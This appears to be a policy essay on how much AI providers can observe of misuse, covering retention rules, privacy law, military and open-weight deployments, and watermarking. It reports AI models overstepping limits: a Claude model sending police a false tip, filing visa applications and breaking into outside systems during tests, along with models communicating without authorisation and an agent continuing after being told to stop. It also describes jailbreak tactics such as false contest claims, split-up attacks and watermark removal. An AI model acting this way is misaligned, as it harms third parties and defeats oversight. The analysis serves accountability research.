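One Russian-speaking group used Anthropic's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It set up AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks themselves) to test whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, to rewrite the malware until they no longer did. A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and ran an ongoing programme to find new flaws in security products. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters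 collective stole data from companies and threatened to publish it.

Anthropic could see a surprising amount in these cases. It knows that the Russian-speaking group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body, and that the group spent several days analyzing a drone's vision system. A company that sells sulphuric acid doesn't learn this kind of detail about its customers. Anthropic probably can because an agent has to read the result of each step before taking the next, so the results pass through the provider's computers. As customers hand more of their work to agents, providers will be able to see more outcomes, at least where those outcomes are digital, as in hacking.

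Nobody can add the companies' figures together or use them to tell which company has the worse problem, because each company reports different things. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make hacking tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The 832 are only the cases with enough detail to study, out of a larger number of bans. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 "networks" since February 2024, and a network can be one person or a whole propaganda office. Google has reported mostly on which governments' hackers use its Gemini models and what for.

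The companies also don't regularly report how long they took to notice misuse. Anthropic says criminals used one stolen API key, the password that identifies a customer's software, for about three weeks. A political hacker ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. Those figures measure how long the use lasted, and Anthropic may have noticed it earlier. If detection takes weeks, it can limit the number of victims but won't protect the first one, because these attackers move quickly. One went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and another attacked some thirty AI companies in four days.

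A regulator would learn more from the typical time between an account's first harmful request and its ban than from another dozen case studies.

These reports count only the misuse that somebody caught. The provider in the illustrative example would report 86 cases whether it had missed 14 others or 14,000. It could estimate how many it missed by reading conversations that the classifier had passed as harmless. But only about five of those nearly 10 million conversations are harmful, so someone choosing at random would have to read about two million, on average, to find each one. It is easier to plant harmful test conversations in the traffic and count how many set off an alarm, but this measures the catch rate only for the tricks that the testers have thought of.

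### Who is asking, and what happens next

Better classifiers will make fewer errors about what a text contains, but they won't help much when the text is the same whether or not its purpose is lawful.

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini refused to help a hacker, then helped after the hacker claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, a contest in which players break into practice systems. Many students do enter such contests and ask the same questions. Legitimate security work and crime can be hard to tell apart even after the fact. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of their own victims.

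Attackers can also disguise an attack by splitting it into small tasks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had given Claude an attack in small pieces and told it that it worked for a security company doing legitimate tests. Anthropic caught them, but they had already targeted about thirty organisations.

Stolen keys cause a different problem because they mislead the provider about who is using an account. Anthropic points out that a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing, or hide behind it, since the logs attribute all activity to the key's owner. The political hacker switched between several stolen keys and blended into the owners' ordinary traffic. An identity check at sign-up doesn't help here, because the real owner passed it. Comparing an account's activity with its own history, as Javadi and colleagues suggested,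 is more likely to detect the theft. For example, a florist's account that starts scanning political parties' websites ought to stand out.

Monitoring is weakest at detecting the ordinary harms that the AI Act was mostly written to address. An agent that steals a database sends its results back to the model, where the provider can see them, but the provider gets no such record when a bank customer misses a deadline because of a wrong answer. A classifier for violence or fraud would not flag a recruiter's rankings either, because any unfairness would appear only across thousands of applicants. The provider could search for hiring uses and test its model on invented CVs, which would be worthwhile but would not replace the recruiter's own tests.

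### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic's experience with its own models in 2026 suggests that a provider with access to the text may not look at it, contrary to what we have assumed so far.

In an automated test on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was given the task of making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

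Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in their records, marked as spam. Both organisations had therefore held a copy of the false tip for more than two months without knowing it was there.

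Another Claude model submitted one application for an American visa through the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of the applications when Anthropic's reviewers noticed them.

Break-ins during security tests took even longer to find. In four cases, Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them internet access. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all such tests and began reviewing its transcripts, the full records of what the models read, wrote and did. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity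 incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch of transcripts. The company found the fourth incident in that batch, which it came across in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

| What the models did | When | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Gained access to an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Did so in three more cases | April 2026 onwards | July 2026 |
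| Applied for 20 visas | May and August 2026 | By early October 2026 |
| Sent police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |

None of the usual excuses applies to these cases, because Anthropic had no customer whose secrets it had to respect and no reseller in between. It had written the instructions, run the models and kept the transcripts, but had not searched them for this kind of behaviour.

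In Anthropic's defence, the security tests ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it normally applies to customers, so it may watch customers' traffic more closely than it watched its own experiments. It also published these findings itself, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the web incidents as minimal. But Anthropic also let 133 million chats with contractors run without its usual biological weapons filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this had raised the real-world risk, but concluded that it was now more likely to have other gaps it didn't know about.

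Anthropic was able to search its transcripts on a very large scale once it decided to, and had not done so earlier because nobody had thought to look. After finding the fourth break-in, it ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. This was the two-stage method from the illustrative example, applied to real records. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, and Anthropic had published the result by 9 September.

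A provider may see the behaviour and still fail to act on it. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar of Texas pointed to a similar failure at OpenAI. A team there had noticed the company's models communicating without authorisation in late May, but the people who could have acted on it did not learn how significant it was.

The authorities gave little weight to how hard it is to read logs. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", and the White House demanded incident reports and corrective action, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

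## What privacy law and customers allow providers to keep and read

Anthropic could search its old test transcripts for break-ins because it had kept them. Many business customers don't let a provider keep their transcripts. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider processes a customer's prompts and returns the answers, but stores neither. It can check each request as it passes through, but it can't reread it later.

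Providers often cite privacy to explain why they can't watch what customers do. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to watch customers more closely, and the customers' reactions showed how much of the obstacle was privacy law.

### Why detection needs a memory

Some misuse shows only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, a user rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times in the hope that one version gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this technique, along with espionage and extortion campaigns, as a reason for storing conversations.

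OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Software that checks only the agent's latest step can't detect this, because the instruction came earlier. Detecting a stolen key also requires a record of the owner's normal use.

A provider can keep some record of a conversation without keeping the full text. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often an account sets them off. This helps against an attacker whose every attempt is flagged, but much less against one who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces, because the classifier flags none of them. If only the classifier results were kept, investigators who learn about a new trick also can't look for it in old conversations.

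A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information about it, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Providers and customers can argue about how much to keep, for how long, and on whose computers.

Zero data retention has always had exceptions, too. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it, whatever the customer's arrangement. Some features also need storage to work. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

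### Anthropic's thirty days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage of all prompts and answers for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform, including other companies' clouds. Both models share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

The rule made no noticeable difference to consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But businesses with zero data retention had to switch storage on for the part of their account that would use the new models. Until they did, the API rejected their requests. They could keep zero retention for older models.

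By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Each access was recorded in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless it had flagged the text or was legally required to keep it.

These are fairly careful rules, but many businesses refused them. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems' reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its secret questions. The same article quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic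 predicted that the rule would be unpopular and that the company could lose business if its rivals didn't adopt one too.

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing that would still look for patterns of misuse. On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative of its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers and with a body whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eligible customers could use the Fable models without any storage until the new system was ready, which ended the June rule for them after twelve weeks.

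### Where the data goes now

Suppose a bank's programmers use Claude under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The prompts and answers then go into storage that the bank rents from a cloud company and can encrypt with its own keys. Anthropic's monitoring software scans a rolling window of this record for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

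If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The case contains no prompts or answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The bank's security team collects the case, looks up the conversations in the bank's own storage and decides what to do.

OpenAI's design is similar, but a customer could also leave the text on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. OpenAI also receives a limited signal about each alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer.

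| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company that supplies the model | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless the customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses | The customer |
| What software reads | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers | Prompts and answers |
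| Who receives alerts | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity |
| When the provider's staff may read | After a flag, with each access logged | Not under fully automated review | Only if the customer shares the text, apart from suspected child abuse images |

The provider's software reads the text in every column, even where its employees can't. A customer that uses its own encryption key still has some control. With the keys described in Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, for example, the customer's cloud company records every operation Anthropic performs with the key.

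The two designs differ most in how they handle a guilty customer. When a thief has stolen a bank's key, or an employee is misusing the model, the bank is the right party to warn. If the customer is planning the attack, it only learns from a Safety Case that somebody has noticed. Anthropic didn't say in its September announcement whether it gets a copy of the Safety Case. However, it limits the scheme to eligible organisations, which are probably less likely to be criminal gangs, and it continues to check individual requests.

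OpenAI can act against a customer that misuses its models, but it has to rely on the label its detection system gave the conversation. When misuse is rare, most alarms are probably false because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, and OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation to check whether a given alarm is correct. An innocent customer may have to show OpenAI the text it wanted to keep private to get its account back.

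Both systems give customers more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank has people for this, but a small medical practice probably doesn't.

Anthropic's system reached public beta in late November 2026. Pogorelec reports that eligible organisations could use it directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's still to come. For some of these options, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's environment. OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. When the two systems were first announced, neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to judge something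 unsafe. Gogia thinks such systems are entirely feasible and that the difficulty is verifying them.

### What European law permits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company handles information about identifiable people. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it for the controller. When a bank's customers ask an AI assistant about their cards, the bank is normally the controller. The software firm that built the assistant is its processor, and the model provider is a further processor working for the firm.

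A processor must follow the controller's instructions. It also has its own duty to keep the data secure, which covers some monitoring for break-ins. If it starts using the data for purposes it has chosen, it counts as a controller for that use under the GDPR, even if the contract calls it a processor.

Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for its API. But in June it decided to store conversations for 30 days to look for misuse of its models, and it chose what to look for. A data protection authority could reasonably conclude that those decisions made it a controller for the monitoring.

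That would not make the monitoring illegal. A controller needs a lawful basis, and a provider can't realistically ask every customer of every bank for consent, so it would probably rely on "legitimate interests". To do that, it must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and not override the rights of the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. Looking for hackers fits these well, but a vague wish to learn how people use the product does not.

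Purpose limitation also bars the provider from reusing data for something incompatible with the reason it collected them, so it can't simply turn logs kept to catch hackers into a list of sales prospects. Data minimisation and the related limit on storage allow it to keep only what it needs, and only for as long as it needs it, so a provider that keeps logs for thirty days would have to be able to explain why seven wouldn't be enough.

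Sensitive data are probably the hardest problem. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, politics and sex lives, and a legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing this information. The provider must also meet one of a short list of conditions, few of which fit misuse monitoring well. EU law separately restricts the handling of data about criminal offences, so a file on suspected criminals is harder to justify than a log of requests.

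The GDPR protects information about people rather than trade secrets, and it allows storage for a good reason, so CX Today overstated the law when it reported that storing proprietary data violates it. The GDPR does add work to storing data. A processor needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor, and companies told Anthropic that they had to notify all their customers and update contracts each time a new party held their data.

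Keeping the logs in the customer's own cloud removes much of that work. It also makes it easier to argue that the monitoring serves the customer's security and that the provider is still only a processor. The argument isn't conclusive, because Anthropic chooses what its software looks for and requires some form of monitoring as a condition of using the model.

EU law also limits what governments can demand. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records, for six months to two years, of who contacted whom. One of the court's main objections was that the directive covered practically everybody, including people with no connection to any crime. A law that required AI providers to store everyone's conversations, which reveal far more than call records, would meet the same objection.

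### What American law permits

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its main federal statute on the subject is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part, the Wiretap Act, forbids people to intercept messages on their way to somebody else. Another, the Stored Communications Act, protects messages in storage.

The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act do little to stop a provider from reading its own traffic. The Wiretap Act has exceptions for consent, which a provider can ask for in its terms, and for steps a communications company must take to protect its service. A provider might also argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and so intercepts nothing. The Stored Communications Act lets a service look at what it stores and mainly restricts disclosing the contents to others. Congress wrote both acts before the web existed, and courts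 have not settled how they apply to a conversation with a model.

Some state laws are stricter. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies that used Google's AI call-centre software sued Google for listening in. A federal judge let the case go ahead in February 2025 because Google allegedly could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models. Other judges have wanted evidence that a supplier actually did so. Under either approach, a supplier that works only for its customer is safer than one that can use the data for its own purposes, much as under the GDPR.

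HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, allows a hospital to give patients' information to an AI provider only under a contract that limits what the provider does with it. But HIPAA does not require the provider to delete everything immediately. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic tells health customers that its HIPAA arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and that they don't need zero data retention as well. A hospital that insists on zero retention may be sensible to do so, but it is usually following its own policy or risk assessment rather than a HIPAA requirement.

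Lawyers have better reasons to worry about human reviewers, because they owe their clients confidentiality and an opponent might argue that a firm gave up legal privilege by letting an outsider read its files. Anthropic's customers named privileged documents, non-public information and drug safety reports as material that only their own cleared staff should review.

For most American business customers, the contract matters more than any statute. A provider that promised zero retention and then stored the customer's text would breach the contract, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deceiving customers. This limit is legally binding, but the provider chose to accept it by signing the contract.

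### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and later argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but it had to comply. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

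OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. Those customers were right to think that a provider not storing their data is safer than one promising to delete it in thirty days. Anthropic's June rule made an exception for data it was legally required to keep, so a similar order could have extended the thirty-day retention period to a year or more.

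It isn't clear whether logs in a customer's cloud would be safer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed this. In American civil cases, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and courts disagree about whether the practical ability to obtain a document counts as control. A plaintiff could argue that a provider whose software reads the logs every day has that ability. The plaintiff could also demand the logs directly from the customer.

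OpenAI stored the chats of a very large number of people for months once a court required it to, so retention was feasible and the usual deletion was a matter of policy.

### The case against looking

The more a provider keeps and reads, the more it intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping records for accountability changes the recorded activity, because people adjust to being recorded. Its survey of 100 practitioners found that record-keeping was widespread and that some employees resisted it. The survey covered record-keeping about algorithms in general, so it is only indirect evidence about chat logs. Cobbe and Singh, who worked on the survey, had also helped to design misuse monitoring in 2020, so they don't object to accountability itself.

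Monitoring can also discourage lawful activity. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies collected, views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply, even though reading them was legal. A security researcher or a novelist may likewise avoid asking a question that would look bad in a log.

False alarms make the intrusion worse. In the hypothetical example of 10 million conversations, a provider that kept every flagged conversation for two years would be storing conversations that looked alarming but came almost entirely from innocent people.

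Anthropic and OpenAI can reply that their new systems avoid most of this, because software scans the text for a few serious dangers and no one at the provider sees it. This is a good answer for a bank worried about its trade secrets.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does less to protect the privacy of a bank's employees than that of the bank itself, because the bank holds the full log, receives the alerts and decides whose conversations to open. An employee who wants to ask whether the bank's fees are legal, or how to report a manager, might well prefer a reviewer at Anthropic who knows neither the employee nor the manager. European employment and data protection law restricts this kind of workplace monitoring, but many American employers need only give notice.

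Narrow monitoring also misses more. Anthropic's system checks for weapons, hacking and stolen credentials, so it doesn't cover unfair hiring tools. A bulk tool like Clio could at least count the hiring uses, but only if the provider keeps the conversations or summarises them before deleting them.

### Who decides how much a provider sees

Two of these limits are technical, so no agreement can remove them. A provider can't find a pattern among requests it has kept no trace of, and software can't search a conversation's text without being able to read it.

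Privacy law mostly limits how a provider monitors the use of its models. In Europe, the provider needs a good reason, a narrow purpose and a short storage period, plus special justification for sensitive data. In the United States, it mainly has to keep its privacy promises and follow the rules of particular industries. A provider that read everything for any purpose would face legal trouble in Europe and possibly in California. One that ran automated checks for serious misuse and deleted unflagged data within weeks would have a reasonable legal defense in both.

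Zero data retention is mostly a commercial limit on what providers keep. Anthropic imposed storage in June, then offered a way around it in September, citing customers' difficulties with the rule. Privacy law contributed to some of those difficulties, but it changed little between the two months. Banks got different treatment from consumers because they could take their business to OpenAI. Conversations on ordinary consumer accounts were stored throughout, even though the GDPR protects a person's chats at least as strongly as a bank's.

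This makes it hard for one provider to monitor more than its rivals do, as Anthropic had said in its August risk report. A government could remove the disadvantage by requiring every provider of highly capable models to look for misuse across requests, while letting customers hold the data. Such a rule would be easier to defend in a European court than storing everyone's chats, particularly if it covered only a few serious dangers and required early deletion.

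## Resold, customer-run and downloadable models: where the provider's view ends

A rule requiring providers to look for misuse across requests works only if the requests reach someone who has that duty. Many customers use a model inside another company's application or cloud, and some run it on their own machines, where its developer receives nothing. The developer's lack of information doesn't always matter, because someone else may have it. This table compares what a developer usually knows under four arrangements.

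| | Another firm's application | Cloud reseller | Customer's isolated network | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The firm, but not its users | Only if the reseller reports it | Yes | No |
| Declared purpose | What the firm says | Only if the reseller reports it | Yes, in the contract | No |
| Pattern of requests | Yes | Usually just totals | No | No |
| Content of requests | Yes, at least while answering | Depends on the contract | No | No |
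| Outcome | Rarely | Rarely | Only if someone reports it | Only if someone reports it |
| Who holds the rest | The firm | The reseller and its customer | The customer | A hosting site, a cloud company or only the user |

### Applications and cloud resellers

A software firm that runs a bank's assistant can attach a user-specific code to each request. If one user keeps asking how to forge documents, the provider can tell the firm to remove that person instead of cutting off the whole bank. Only the firm or the bank can match the code to a name. A user banned from one application can also sign up for another, where the provider sees a new code and probably takes them for a new person.

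Some uses never reach the API. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), some of Anthropic's customers supplied the US government with products that contained its Claude model, or that they had made with Claude's help. Each use of a product that contains Claude sends a request to wherever the model is running, but running a program that Claude only wrote sends no request. Anthropic could process every line of a payroll system's code, for example, without ever learning that the system underpays people.

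Over 1,000 organisations used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud in early 2023, and over 18,000 did by the end of that year, according to figures that Williams and colleagues cite. Cloud resellers run the models on their own computers, bill the customers and keep any stored text. Amazon, for example, has told customers of its Bedrock service that it doesn't share their prompts with the models' developers.

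A developer can set conditions on a reseller, so one that asks only for payment has chosen to know little more than the total paid. Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026, for example, also applied on other companies' clouds, because customers could not get its best models without accepting the rule.

Sometimes information about how a model is being used still reaches the developer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The agency had reason to complain because it wanted the model to work. But developers can't rely on complaints to reveal misuse, since a customer who is misusing a model and getting good answers has no reason to complain.

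### A model on a military network

The best-documented case of a model that its developer cannot observe involves the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, and the lawsuits put the technical arrangements on the public record.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work that can analyse Top Secret documents. According to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud companies and the department test each version before using it, and after that Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring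 software can't block anything.

Anthropic knew who its customer was and what the customer had agreed to. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these terms "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

Anthropic had an interest in giving this account, because the department had accused it of being able to sabotage the model during a military operation. But the government never rebutted Anthropic's evidence, and it later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access, so the account is probably as reliable as any we will get of a classified system.

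According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had raised with a contractor Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports in the court record link to the raid. The district court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use. The department still cited the questioning when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from sensitive government systems.

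Canada's chemical companies promise to ask how customers use their products. Anthropic asked a customer a similar question, and the customer treated it as evidence of disloyalty. A provider with one very powerful customer may have good commercial reasons not to ask.

In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had told the Washington judges that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply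 Label* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was never meant to cover a supplier openly enforcing its own restrictions.

The majority was right about the facts, whether or not it was right about the law. A provider that can't see or stop a use today can still decide how the next version will behave. Anthropic can answer for that training and for the terms it agreed to, but only the department knows whether the department has kept to them. Congress and the department's inspector general can ask for the department's records.

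Private companies also run models on their own servers, and they usually have much less need for secrecy. A provider could require such a customer to keep logs and let an auditor inspect them, since business software firms have long written audit rights into their licences.

### After the download

The developer of an open-weight model starts with less information about its users. Its licence may forbid harmful uses, but most people who download a model don't have to give their name or purpose. Vetting the first recipients doesn't help for long. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan.

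The largest open models are too big for a home computer, which gives other companies a chance to see who is using them. Some have a trillion parameters, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so just loading such a model takes eight chips. Storing the parameters less precisely can halve this, but most people would still have to rent the chips or pay a company that already runs the model.

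A company that runs the model for others can see the same things as any API provider. If it only rents out the chips, it knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but generally not the model's output. Smaller models can run on a laptop, where only the user can see how they are used.

Sites that host models have records too. Hugging Face, the best-known of them, reportedly held over 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, and many seemed to be modified versions of existing ones. Uploaders often name the model they started from, so a developer can look for versions of its model that someone has altered to remove refusals. Download counts are harder to interpret, because one download may serve a company's million users, while an automated test may download the same file every night and never use it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety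 Report*, an update for governments on technical safeguards, that open models also circulate on dark-web forums, where a developer can expect no cooperation.

A developer that offers the same model through its own API can study that traffic in bulk, as Anthropic did with Clio. This should give a fairly good picture of ordinary private use, because a recruiter who runs the model privately probably wants much the same from it as one who uses the API. It would reveal little about criminal use, because criminals have the best reason to download the model instead of using the API.

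### Tracing a model from what it leaves behind

Suppose the police find a website that sells a chatbot for writing scam emails, and want to know which model it runs on. They can start by asking the chatbot, since developers often train a model to give its name. But the site's owner can train it to give another name, and models trained on another company's outputs sometimes give that company's name by mistake.

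A developer can make a model easier to identify by training it, before release, to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. Police can then type the phrase into a suspected scam site and look for the reply. Developers can also embed a pattern in the weights themselves. If they haven't, researchers can compare two models and judge whether someone made one by fine-tuning the other, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Comparing the weights directly requires a copy of the suspect model, which the owner of a scam site is unlikely to hand over.

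If the police have only the emails, they need a mark in the text. In a common method of watermarking text, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and a disfavoured half before it chooses each word. It then leans towards the favoured half. People writing without the key use favoured words about half the time. If a text has *n* words and *g* of them are favoured, its distance from chance, in standard deviations, is

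*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

A 200-word email with 140 favoured words scores about 5.7, and fewer than one unmarked email in ten million would score that high by chance. A 20-word message with 14 favoured words has the same proportion but scores only 1.8, and about one unmarked message in 17 would score at least that high. Watermarks of this kind are therefore much better at identifying essays than text messages. If the sender has another model reword the long email, the count of favoured words falls back towards 100 and the watermark disappears.

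Anthropic has publicly explained how Claude's text watermark works. The method suits a model that stays on the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software that picks the words and can leave out the marking step.

Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove, forge or degrade these marks with fairly simple methods, and that defences lag behind the attacks. Forgery may be the bigger problem for accountability, because someone could put a developer's mark on text that its model didn't generate. Even a perfect mark identifies only the model, so the police would still have to find the person who sent the email. A developer could give each user a differently marked copy, but Bengio and colleagues warn that very broad tracking could become surveillance of legitimate research.

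AI agents leave traces with other people as well, since they visit websites, send emails and buy things. Researchers have proposed giving agents digital identities that a shop could check to see who had authorized an agent to act. These schemes are at an early stage, and Bengio and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether they will work on a large scale.

Incident reports can reveal patterns of misuse even when nobody is watching the users. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Investigators can learn of such patterns from the images and from forums where offenders discuss their methods.

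Other harms are poorly documented. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which modifying a model had caused concrete harm. They suggest this is partly because a causal link is hard to prove, and partly because news reports rarely mention the underlying model or whether anyone had modified it. Incident databases could help by always including fields for both details. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues also want developers to report near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but didn't.

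### How much use is out of sight

All this matters more because downloadable models are capable. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and reported that the gap had narrowed over time.

If that lag holds, an ability that a closed provider offers only to vetted security firms will probably appear, less than a year later, in a model anyone can download for free. Trusted-access programmes give defenders a head start, which they should use quickly.

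Nobody knows what share of AI use runs on downloaded models, because nobody can count the requests to private copies. Running them is probably not a fringe activity, since Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of models.

Most companies that run open models probably want them for work such as customer service and coding, so the uses developers can't observe may be about as routine as the ones they can. Companies also have addresses and legal departments, so a regulator can ask them how they are using a model even if its developer is abroad and doesn't know.

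### Who should have duties when someone modifies a model

People who modify a model can make it more dangerous at little cost, by weakening its safeguards or improving its abilities. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than using five times the computation in training would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A company can also weaken a model's refusals accidentally when it fine-tunes the model on ordinary data.

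Williams and colleagues consider three responses for the EU and the UK. Governments could put duties on the original developer, put them on whoever modifies the model, or pass no new rules and rely on guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by others' carelessness.

The case for placing duties on original developers is that there are few of them, they have money and expertise, and many already do some of what the law would require. But a developer with such duties might forbid useful modifications, or store all users' chats for long periods to prove that it was monitoring them. The regulator would also have no direct power over the person who made the dangerous change. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbade the parent to do.

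Williams and colleagues admit that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. Those that a developer can carry out before release survive, while those that depend on keeping hold of the model mostly don't:

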